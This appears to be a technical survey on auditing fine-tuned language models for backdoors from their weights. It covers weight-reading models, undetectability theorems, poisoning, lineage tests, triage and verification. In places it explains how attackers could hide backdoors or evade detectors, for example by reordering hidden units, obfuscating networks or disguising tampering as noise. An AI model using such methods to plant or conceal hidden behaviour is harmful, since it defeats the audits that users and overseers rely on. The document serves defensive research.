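| Triggers of 20 new backdoors, four answers each | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| 22 models unlike the training examples, eight answers each | 45.5% | 27.4% |

An auditor can't tell which of several answers is correct, so the second column of scores is the better guide. These scores probably also overstate the method's performance, because ceselder chose this version for its results on the same tests. After five more training cycles, the share of backdoors with at least one correct trigger fell from 60% to 35%.

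The trigger result is consistent with Goel and colleagues' failure to recover any triggers. *LoRAcles* claims success with semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a request. For example, one of Shenoy and colleagues' models adds errors only when asked to fix spelling. A description of the training data can easily include such a trigger, unlike a random three-digit code, which has no meaning.

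The way developers make the example models matters as much as their number. *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* describes a LoRAcle trained on example models with different personas. With 1,000 personas taught by ordinary fine-tuning, it gave at least one correct answer for 59.4% of AuditBench models. With 11,000, the share fell to 52.3%. The share with 11,000 personas was 72.8% when each example model learned to match a teacher model's probabilities for its 20 most likely next tokens, instead of only the most likely one. Even then, the share was only 33.3% for models unlike the training examples.

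The rank of the input can also affect how well these models work. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder describes a version trained on 25,000 LoRAs with ranks from 1 to 32. On AuditBench, it found the behavior at least once for 8.9% of models when given one direction per matrix, 35.7% with 32 and 42.9% with 48, but 32.1% with 64.

An earlier version scored 0% because it never learned to use the vectors. ceselder attributes this to a scaling rule that made the vectors' lengths vary 32-fold between ranks. But the program normalizes the vectors before adding them, which should remove such differences, so the rule may have caused the failure earlier, while the example LoRAs were training. Grading answers against loosely worded descriptions of the behaviors also raised scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

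A LoRAcle can describe some of what a full fine-tune has learned, but *LoRAcles* warns that it finds only the most prominent changes and often makes things up. For full fine-tunes, the Qwen3-Coder version first reduces each matrix's delta to its 16 strongest directions, which can discard much of what a fine-tune has learned, as with the Llama 2 chat model.

### Readers depend on the base model's coordinates

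Both LoRAcles and the adapters that run the suspect work only with the base model they were trained on, which is convenient when thousands of fine-tunes share one base. The suspect must also keep the base's internal coordinates. Reordering the suspect's hidden units would mislead a LoRAcle, as it misled the untrained readouts.

Boëlle and colleagues add the adapter directly to the suspect model, so permuting the suspect's weights would affect their approach unless the auditor reordered the adapter in the same way. Goel and colleagues' adapter changes every linear layer outside the embeddings, including those that feed the hidden units, and in a reordered suspect those changes would apply to the wrong units. This contradicts Boëlle and colleagues' claim that adding the adapter directly makes their approach naturally unaffected by permutations.

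## What is proved about deliberately hidden changes

An attacker can evade a particular detector by reordering hidden units or making some other change, but someone else can then build a better detector. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, a trainer can prevent this by hiding a change from every possible test of the weights. None of these networks is an ordinary fine-tune of a public language model.

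### Two kinds of undetectability

The definitions come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). An honest training procedure produces only a model, while a tampered one also produces a secret key. The key's owner can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. A test takes a model from one of the two procedures and either flags it as tampered or doesn't. Its advantage is the share of tampered models it flags minus the share of honest ones. A test that flags 60% of tampered models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5, while one that flags models at random has an advantage of zero.

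A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the test can only run the model, while in the white-box version it also gets all the weights.

Statistical undetectability is stronger, because it also covers tests with unlimited computing power. The largest advantage any test can have is called the total variation distance between the honest and tampered models. For example, the total variation distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01, so no test of a single toss can tell them apart with an advantage above 0.01.

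Both kinds of undetectability compare training procedures, not individual files. Training involves random choices, so each procedure can produce many different sets of weights. If the honest procedure always produced the same known file, an auditor could detect any change by comparing the suspect file with it. A theorem about undetectability therefore has to specify what honest models look like.

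### Hiding from efficient tests

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the new classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The guarantee holds only against auditors who can't read the weights, which is a good argument for reading them. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that inspecting the weights easily reveals the added mechanism.

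Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers still can't efficiently detect the tampering. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For ReLU networks, it assumes that no efficient method can detect a group of fully connected nodes planted in a large random graph.

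Both results have weaknesses. Eggen and colleagues point out that in the ReLU case, the best efficient test's advantage shrinks as the network grows, but more slowly than cryptographers usually require. In the Fourier case, the key is less useful than it seems, because people without it can efficiently find input changes that work even better. As a defense against hidden changes, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers and verify that the trainer used them.

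*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, if the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation makes a program hard to understand without changing what it does. The kind used here guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The theorem assumes that such obfuscation is possible and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

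It also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their networks before release, for example to protect trade secrets. Otherwise, an auditor could flag every obfuscated network. Known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow to use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Their version for language models also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

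### Hiding from any test

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved statistical undetectability for a class of deep networks. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random, normally distributed numbers with far fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
- The later layers have bounded distortion, which limits how much they can stretch or shrink the distance between any two vectors.
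- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The second condition excludes ReLU units, so Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The condition also excludes later layers with fewer outputs than inputs, and therefore ordinary classifiers that end in ten scores. Networks that meet the conditions can still be useful. Bogdanov and colleagues trained one to turn pictures of clothes into vectors, and a linear classifier using these vectors was about 89% accurate, while purely linear models reach at most about 84%.

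The backdoor is a secret vector z. For any input x, the model gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x, and the two inputs are said to collide. Collisions could be harmful in a system that compares pictures by their vectors, because it could wrongly match two pictures. But the theorem doesn't give the trainer a way to control what the model outputs, for example to make a language model print "HACKED" or comply with a harmful request.

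If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the total variation distance between honest and tampered models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a simple test, which flags models whose first layer has a slightly low Frobenius norm, comes close to this limit. The squared norm of an honest first layer averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn), and tampering lowers the average by about m.

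If m is 100 and n is one million, the squared norm averages 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000, and tampering lowers it by about 100. The test would then have an advantage of only about 0.003. An auditor would have to average the squared norms of about 80,000 models from the same trainer for the difference to reach two standard errors.

The distributions can be this close because honest networks contain colliding inputs too. If the lattice problems behind the new post-quantum encryption standards are hard, nobody can find these inputs efficiently. The main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows a vector that produces collisions. Similarly, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, while someone who is given only the result may be unable to find them. Examining the number can't show who knows its factors. An auditor with unlimited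 computing power could find colliding inputs by trying every possibility, but would also find them in honest networks.

Tests that run the model don't help either, because the same bound applies to every test that starts from the weights. For example, tampering can't lower a model's expected accuracy by more than the total variation distance. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a harmless use for this kind of secret, in which a trainer could reveal z to prove that they trained the model. Anyone could check the proof by running the model on two inputs.

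In a small experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues multiplied a tampered 10 × 100 matrix by the secret vector, and the result had a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best vector that three search methods found gave a length of 0.03. But the statistical guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor this strong, because a test with enough computing time could detect it. The researchers think that efficient tests might still fail to detect it, but they haven't proved this.

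### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Judging a model is easier when the auditor is also given a suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from this distribution. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function and an ordinary input, or the backdoored function and the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

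Defense is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose the trigger before choosing the original function, they could start with a function that already treats that input unusually and "backdoor" it by removing the exception. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which these functions can assign every combination of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is above t" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single number, some choice of t gives either answer, but no choice gives yes for 3 and no for 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest possible chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the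 share of answers the backdoor changes, with a cap of one half because the defender can always guess. A backdoor that changes one answer in a million is therefore easy to recognize if the VC dimension is 1,000, but can be very hard to recognize if it is a million.

The defender runs the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs, which probably misses the few inputs whose outputs were changed. From this sample, the defender learns to predict the output for the suspicious input and compares the prediction with the function's actual output. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, the defense is also efficient.

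Some functions are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a billion reaches a given answer 30 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs almost always needs such a deep answer, so the defender can check how many tests the tree applies to the suspicious input.

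This check examines how the function works instead of learning from its outputs, and auditors hope to examine weights in the same way. But Christiano and colleagues show that looking for rarely used parts can fail. They give a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, although each of its gates receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight.

They also prove, under the same assumptions as Kalavasis and colleagues, that no efficient defender can win the game against every circuit of reasonable size, even when given the trigger, because the attacker can obfuscate the circuit. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their specific construction, but that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

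### Relearning a rule that came from poisoned labels

Many attackers add poisoned examples to the training data instead of editing the weights themselves. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether they can install a trigger rule that defenders can't work out. The rule V(x) equals 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. It might look for a single word or for something broader, such as a writing style, which allows unlimited triggers. Kaneko proves that defenders with enough labeled examples can always relearn the rule if it entered training only through the labels of the data.

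The proof uses the attacker's training procedure to learn V. The procedure takes m examples labeled with V and produces a model that gives the attacker's chosen response to most triggers and to few other inputs. Anyone can then predict V on a new input by running the model and checking for that response. A defender with m labeled examples from the same distribution can repeat the procedure and expect the same error rates. For example, if the model misses 5% of triggers and gives the chosen response to 2% of other inputs, and 10% of inputs are triggers, it misjudges 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.3% of inputs.

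Efficient poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn efficiently, since successful poisoning would be an efficient way to learn it. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key, like the rule, affects the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each rule, an attacker trained a backdoored model, and a defender trained the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger, with equally many examples. The first two rules in the table applied to lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The other three rules came from published attacks. The table shows average accuracy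 on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a secret position | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and the defender did about equally well on every rule. For the weighted sum, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new inputs, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

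The theorem requires the defender to already have labeled examples, including a representative set of triggers. As Kaneko notes, having the weights doesn't provide these examples. An auditor checking a new model usually has none. An auditor who had several examples of a fixed trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" could spot the phrase without retraining. The result is more useful after an incident, when defenders have collected some triggers and want to block others that follow the same rule.

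Defenders can sometimes get the examples by running the suspect model. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, and labeled each one by whether the model gave the attacker's response. The trigger rules required one to ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels, but with three to eight, it took roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's exact response, which an auditor may not know.

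### Fine-tunes of a public base model

An auditor of a fine-tune can compare its weights with the base model's, so the assumptions of several of these theorems don't hold. The white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues assume that the dishonest trainer supplies a random first layer. A fine-tune inherits its first layer from the base, and the auditor can check whether it has changed. If the base model's developer planted the backdoor, the delta doesn't contain it, so the auditor needs some other reason to trust the base. Current language models also don't meet Bogdanov and colleagues' conditions, because training changes their first layer and nothing bounds the distortion of the later ones.

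Fine-tuning also uses random numbers. LoRA's matrix A, for example, starts with random values, and some versions of LoRA never change them. A fixed A resembles the frozen layer in the theorem, but the input also passes through the base model's weights. Two inputs that collide in A generally don't collide in the whole model, so the theorem doesn't apply to these versions.

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues doesn't cover ordinary fine-tunes, because honest developers don't normally obfuscate them. An obfuscated network's matrices wouldn't correspond to the base model's, so an auditor couldn't subtract the base from it and would have good reason to reject the network.

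*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest theorem. The theorem covers pretrained image classifiers that end in ordinary ReLU layers, and it holds even if the auditor knows the pretrained weights. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient method can detect faint extra variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Under this assumption, any efficient test's advantage over random guessing shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider. The theorem doesn't give a numerical bound on that advantage for a network of a particular size.

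However, the theorem compares tampered models with copies of the pretrained model that have random noise in some of their weights, not with ordinary fine-tunes. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy copies don't occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the noise is too small to change the model's classifications. A sound backdoor detector therefore has to accept the noisy copies, so it must also accept the tampered models. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, the noisy copies classified 97.2% to almost 100% of inputs the same way as the originals.

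This argument works for detectors that test only for backdoors, but an auditor can also check whether a delta looks like ordinary fine-tuning. A rule that rejects any delta resembling random noise would reject both the noisy copies and the tampered models. The theorem doesn't rule out such a rule, and it would reject few honest models if honest developers don't publish noisy copies.

Eggen and colleagues use more natural models, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. They tested it on two kinds of image classifier and considered only cases where the auditor has no clean model for comparison. Their tampered classifier differs from the clean one only in the output layer, so an auditor with both versions could see which layer had changed.

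Even an auditor who notices a suspicious delta may never find the trigger. Draguns and colleagues (2024) designed backdoors for transformers whose triggers no efficient method can find, even with access to all the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, this design doesn't fully hide that someone has modified the model. The hash program described earlier has the same limitation.

The results that favor defenders apply more directly to fine-tunes, but they don't help much with a first audit. Kaneko's theorem covers a fine-tune whose trigger rule came only from poisoned labels, if the auditor has examples of the trigger. It doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, manipulates the training randomness or optimizes the poisoned inputs against a secret key. Christiano and colleagues' defense needs a suspicious input to check, and its guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers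 in large networks, because their VC dimension is so high.

Nobody has proved whether an attacker can make a malicious fine-tune of a language model that no efficient test can distinguish from honest fine-tunes of the same base. The precise question depends on which datasets, learning rates and training methods count as honest. If only one public recipe and dataset count, the auditor could repeat the training and compare the results. If every fine-tune on Hugging Face counts, an attacker has many more ways to make a malicious change look honest, and nobody can describe the honest distribution exactly. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues found backdoors in weights, but this doesn't show that every backdoor can be found, because an attacker might hide one better.

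## Which audit claims weights can support

An auditor who can't rule out every hidden change can still make narrower claims. The seven below are ordered roughly from claims an auditor can settle by examining the weights to one that, for general models, can't be settled that way.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: two files or layers are the same | A comparison of every stored number | The reference file is the right one | One differing number |
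| Lineage: two models weren't trained independently | A similarity that independent training would almost never produce | Training treats all hidden units alike | Proof of separate training from different random weights |
| Conformity: the delta fits a declared recipe | The delta's rank and the list of changed matrices | The auditor has the true base | A change that the recipe doesn't allow |
| Triage: this model deserves closer testing | A score that is rare among clean models | The clean models resemble the suspect | Similar scores in many clean models |
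| Content: the fine-tune involved this topic or token | A topic or token that stands out against other fine-tunes | The suspect keeps the base's coordinates | Training data that doesn't contain it |
| Bounded change: outputs move by at most so much | A proof for every input in a stated range | The proof matches the arithmetic of the running model | One input with a larger change |
| Absence: no hidden behavior exists | A proof for every possible input | The auditor can define every bad behavior | One working trigger |

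### Identity

An auditor can check whether two files are the same by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the whole file. Matching hashes mean, for all practical purposes, that the files are identical. A mismatch is less informative. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that any change to the weights breaks the match. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. After a mismatch, the auditor has to compare the stored numbers matrix by matrix, which can also show that a fine-tune left particular layers unchanged.

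If two models have identical weights and run on the same software, everything an auditor knows about one also holds for the other, including whether it has a backdoor. If only some layers match, the auditor can conclude much less, because an unchanged layer can still behave differently when an earlier layer gives it different inputs.

### Lineage

A delta means little if the auditor subtracts the wrong base, and developers often don't name the right one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent, and that the site doesn't verify the parents developers do list.

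*Independence Tests for Language Models* tests whether two models began training from independent random weights. It measures how unlikely the similarity between the models would be if they had. Models that began this way count as independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

The simplest test relies on the symmetry of hidden units. Random starting weights favor no particular order of the units, and common optimizers treat all units alike, so training is just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of A as A itself. The auditor makes 99 shuffled copies of A and ranks them, along with the original, by their similarity to B. If B is independent of A, the original is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has exactly a 1% chance of coming first. If B is a fine-tune of A, its units are still in A's order, and the original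 almost certainly comes first.

This probability is the p-value, and it is exact for models of any size. The test assumes nothing about how B was trained, but it does assume that A's training method does not depend on a unit's position. A method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate this assumption.

With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version gets much lower p-values by pairing each unit of A with a similar unit of B and checking whether the paired units have the same positions in both models. For independent models, every pairing is equally likely. With four units, all four pairs would have matching positions by chance one time in 24, and with thousands of units this practically never happens. The hidden units of each layer can be shuffled separately, so the layers give independent p-values, which the test combines into one.

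The researchers applied these tests to 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. The tests identified all 69 pairs, out of 210, that had a common origin. For Llama 2 and its descendants CodeLlama and Llemma, the faster version gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, even though Llemma had trained on another 750 billion tokens. Comparing outputs was less reliable. By one measure, CodeLlama's predictions were further from Llama 2's than those of Amber, an unrelated model. The faster test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, wasn't independent of Llama 2 70B.

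A large p-value doesn't prove independence, because a developer can shuffle the hidden units after fine-tuning. Each hidden unit in a SwiGLU block has a row in the gate matrix and a row in the up matrix, and a shuffle has to move both rows together. A more robust version of the test therefore pairs the units of the two models by their gate values, pairs them again by their up values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if the models are related, but they agree only by chance if the models are independent.

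There is no proof that the robust version's results are true p-values, but on the 141 independent pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The researchers also replaced Vicuna's 32 feed-forward blocks, one at a time, with wider blocks trained from scratch to imitate them. The test still detected Vicuna's relationship to Llama 2, the model it was fine-tuned from, every time. It can also compare individual layers, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably used to build Llama 3.2 3B. The test isn't weight-only, though, because it gets the gate and up values by running both models on text.

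Thakur and Khoury's test works even if the hidden units have been shuffled, and it doesn't require running either model. It multiplies each block's output matrix by its input matrix, which cancels any reordering or rescaling of the hidden units. Training pushes these products toward a multiple of the identity matrix, so even independently trained models tend to have similar products. The test therefore subtracts that multiple of the identity before comparing them. For example, a product with rows (3, 1) and (0, 1) has an average diagonal entry of 2, so subtracting twice the identity leaves (1, 1) and (0, −1). On small GPT-2-style models, the resulting score separated all descendants from independent models and from models trained to imitate the original.

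This test computes p-values by comparing the suspect's score with those of independently trained models. With n such models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.01 takes 99 of them, all with the same shape as the suspect. Shuffled copies take almost no compute to make by comparison. Rotating the residual stream by U would also change a product M into UMUᵀ, and the score doesn't correct for that.

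None of these tests can distinguish a parent from a sibling. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes an earlier method, MoTHer, that uses weights to infer the direction of descent within a collection of models. The problem is easier with a list of candidate parents. Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 models of documented parentage with eight candidate bases. Their method identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the candidates included it, and produced no false positives among the other 107 pairs.

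A proven relationship still says little about behavior, since a backdoored fine-tune is as closely related to its base as an honest one.

### Conformity

An auditor who has the right base model can use the delta to refute many claims about how a developer made a model. Suppose a developer says it fine-tuned only the attention matrices, using rank-16 LoRA. Each attention delta should then have at most 16 nonzero singular values, and every other delta should be exactly zero, so a single changed MLP weight would refute the claim.

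Rounding makes the rank harder to check. If the developer merged the adapter into the base and stored the result in bf16, rounding errors would give the delta full rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with weights near 0.02, random rounding errors would typically be about 0.000035, and the largest singular value of the error matrix would be about 0.0045. A 17th singular value of 0.004 in the delta would therefore be compatible with a declared rank of 16, but one of 0.05 would not. Rounding errors aren't fully random when the updates are very small, so the auditor should set the threshold by merging and rounding some adapters of known rank.

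An auditor can also check a declared merge. If a model is 70% one fine-tune and 30% another fine-tune of the same base, its delta is the same mixture of their deltas, and a least-squares fit recovers the percentages. Bin Adil and Aamir did this using only a small sample of each model's weights. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. For another, whose mixture varied by layer, the estimated and published values had a correlation of 0.999.

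A delta that is consistent with the training recipe can still come from poisoned data. Goel and colleagues, for example, fit hidden topics into rank-1 adapters. A detailed record of the training run could support a stronger claim, but Thakur and Khoury note that models already released usually lack such a record.

### Triage

Triage sorts models by how urgently they need further testing, so a detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters are bad, and a detector flags 95% of bad adapters and 1% of clean ones. On average it will flag 9.5 bad adapters and 99.9 clean ones, or about 109 in total. About 8.7% of the flagged adapters are bad, which is 87 times the share in the whole collection.

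The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure. A test on 50 clean adapters can't rule out a rate of 6%, and at that rate the detector would flag about 600 clean adapters out of the 10,000.

The next step is to run the flagged models and search for triggers. Suppose the search finds 88% of bad models, about the same as the best method that Khilar cites, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If the two methods make independent errors, the results are:

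| Method | Models searched | Bad adapters found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search on every adapter | 10,000 | 8.8 | 100 |
| Weight scan, then trigger search | 109 | 8.4 | 1 |

Scanning the weights first would reduce the number of bad adapters caught by less than 0.5 on average, while avoiding 99% of the searches and nearly all the false alarms. The two methods' errors may not be independent in practice, for example if an unusual but harmless fine-tune causes errors in both. Reese and colleagues suggest the same combination, because a weight scan is fast but gives only a probability, while a successful search produces the trigger. They also found that one of their weight-based detectors sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence scores, so an auditor should use the scores to decide what to test first rather than treat them as probabilities.

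A detector also needs reference models whose weights an auditor can compare with the suspect's. Some TrojAI researchers sorted the entries of each matrix by size so that reordering the units would have no effect. In one case, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on image models trained from scratch. But sorting also discards information about position, which is useful in fine-tuned models because they mostly keep the base model's order. In one case with fine-tuned models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

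### Content

A weight scan can support the claim that a fine-tune involved a topic or token, but not a claim about what the model does with it. The control models described earlier gave normal answers after the word "BadMagic", yet their weights pointed to the word almost as strongly as those of the backdoored models. To find out how a model responds to a word, an auditor has to prompt the model with it.

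If the scan narrows a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens to a shortlist of 20, the number of possible three-token phrases falls from 125 trillion to 8,000. The auditor can add each phrase to a few ordinary prompts and look for phrases that change the suspect's answers but not the base's. Among 8,000 phrases, some will seem to work by chance, so the auditor should retest the best ones on new prompts. If a phrase flips 45 of 50 new answers in the suspect and none in the base, it is clearly a trigger. If no phrase works, the trigger may be longer than three tokens or include a token that isn't on the shortlist.

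Some methods search for triggers faster by treating a trigger's values as continuous numbers, but Wurm shows that this can produce false triggers. In Wurm's example, a network checks whether an input is 0 or 1. Setting the input to ½ turns off both the feature for 0 and the feature for 1, which makes a clean network look backdoored even though no real input can do this. An auditor should therefore confirm any trigger with real tokens.

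The medical audit in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* also shows what running a model adds to a weight scan. The scan found changes throughout MedGemma's layers, and the researchers used it as what they call a "routing step" to choose which parts to test. They then ran the base model with different fractions of the delta added. Adding half of the delta produced 86% of the gain on medical questions. On 7,325 non-medical questions, the full fine-tune scored only 0.9 points higher than the base. That average combines a drop of 3.5 points on some groups of questions with gains on others. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the results, so the drop may partly reflect chance. The weight scan did not show which subjects had improved or got worse.

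### Bounded change

Running a model on samples can't prove that its outputs never change by more than a certain amount. General bounds based on a delta's norm cover every input, but they are usually far too loose to be useful. For a ReLU network, exact verification can in principle give the smallest valid bound.

For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly check every input with that pattern. But sixty units allow up to 2⁶⁰ patterns, about a billion billion, which is too many to check one by one. Practical tools therefore first calculate rough bounds on each unit's value. If these show that a unit is always on or always off over the inputs in question, the tool doesn't have to consider both cases. This happens more often when the range of inputs is narrow.

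Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether any allowed input to a network gives a specified kind of output is NP-complete. A yes answer is easy to check if you know which of the network's units are on and which are off, but no known method always finds that pattern quickly. The problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also repaired an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, which relied on guessing the input without showing that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits.

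The difficulty remains even for very narrow networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer, deciding whether the output always stays within 1/8 of zero is co-NP-complete.

An auditor can apply the same methods to two models by treating the difference between their outputs as the output of one larger network. Take the two-unit network from earlier,

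f(x) = ReLU(2x) + 3·ReLU(−x),

and change the 3 to a 2. For x between −1 and 1, the original's output is between 0 and 3, and the changed network's is between 0 and 2. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 3. But the hidden units are the same in both networks, so the difference is exactly −ReLU(−x), which is never larger than 1 in size.

*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a method that tracks such differences layer by layer. It proved two identical networks equivalent in a single pass, which existing tools failed to do. Paulsen (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, tightened the bounds. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proposed a form of equivalence based on the networks' confidence. It gives guarantees for large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen inputs.

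Exact verification works only for much smaller or simpler models than current language models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems for networks of about a hundred to 138 million parameters. For the largest network, an image classifier, some problems allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. The team that proposed these tests had simplified the transformers to make them easier to verify. The verification tools didn't necessarily solve every problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as still challenging to verify.

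According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing guarantees for large language models cover things like the surrounding software or the model's average behavior on a certain distribution of prompts, but not the network's worst case. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves some exact claims about a model the size of GPT-2, but only about how it closes quotation marks on a declared set of prompts, and it reports a counterexample outside that set. It also verifies a specially constructed version of the model, using exact fractions instead of the rounded arithmetic of real hardware.

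Wurm shows that proving that every sufficiently small delta is harmless is even harder than verifying one fixed network. In a fixed network, the weights are constants that multiply unknown inputs. If the weights can vary too, unknowns multiply each other, so the methods based on linear programming no longer apply. Wurm proves that the problem remains hard in the worst case even if each weight can vary only slightly.

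### Absence

To claim that a model has no hidden behavior, an auditor has to rule out every trigger for every behavior they consider bad. Wurm proves that even if a method can query a perfect verifier for individual triggers, it can't always decide in a manageable number of queries whether a ReLU network has one, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Some networks may still be easy to clear.

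A negative weight scan is much weaker evidence than a proof. In the screening example, about one unflagged adapter in 20,000 is bad, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. But this assumes that the detector catches 95% of all attacks, and its developers can only have measured how well it catches the attacks they tested. Suppose five of the ten bad adapters use a new method that the detector flags no more often than clean adapters. On average, 5.2 bad adapters then remain among the 9,895 it doesn't flag, or about one in 1,900. The scan has only about halved the risk, and the auditor can't tell from the scores that it missed the new method.

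More scans of the same kind don't solve this problem, because they may all miss the same attack. The undetectability theorems show that, for some kinds of network, every efficient scan would miss it. A backdoor that was already in the base model isn't in the delta. Reese and colleagues warn that even after someone finds a backdoor and tries to remove it, defenders can't be certain the model is clean. They recommend combining checks on a model's origin with filtering and monitoring while it runs.

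Auditors can support narrower claims of absence. If a suspect model's weights are identical to the base model's, fine-tuning can't have added a backdoor to them. For a small network, a verifier may be able to prove that no input in a stated range produces a particular output. An auditor can also report that a scan found none of the backdoors it was designed to detect, and state how often the scan detected such backdoors in tests.

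### Behavior that ordinary tests never elicit

Weight-only analysis is most useful for finding a backdoor with a rare trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the backdoored model can pass every behavioral test, and running more prompts of the same kind won't help. In the screening example, such tests could miss all ten bad adapters, while the weight scan would flag nine or ten of them. The scan can work because the backdoor is stored somewhere in the weights, whether or not anyone activates it.

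This has already happened with the less conspicuous of Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale models. The weight delta revealed the whales even though comparing outputs on ordinary text did not.
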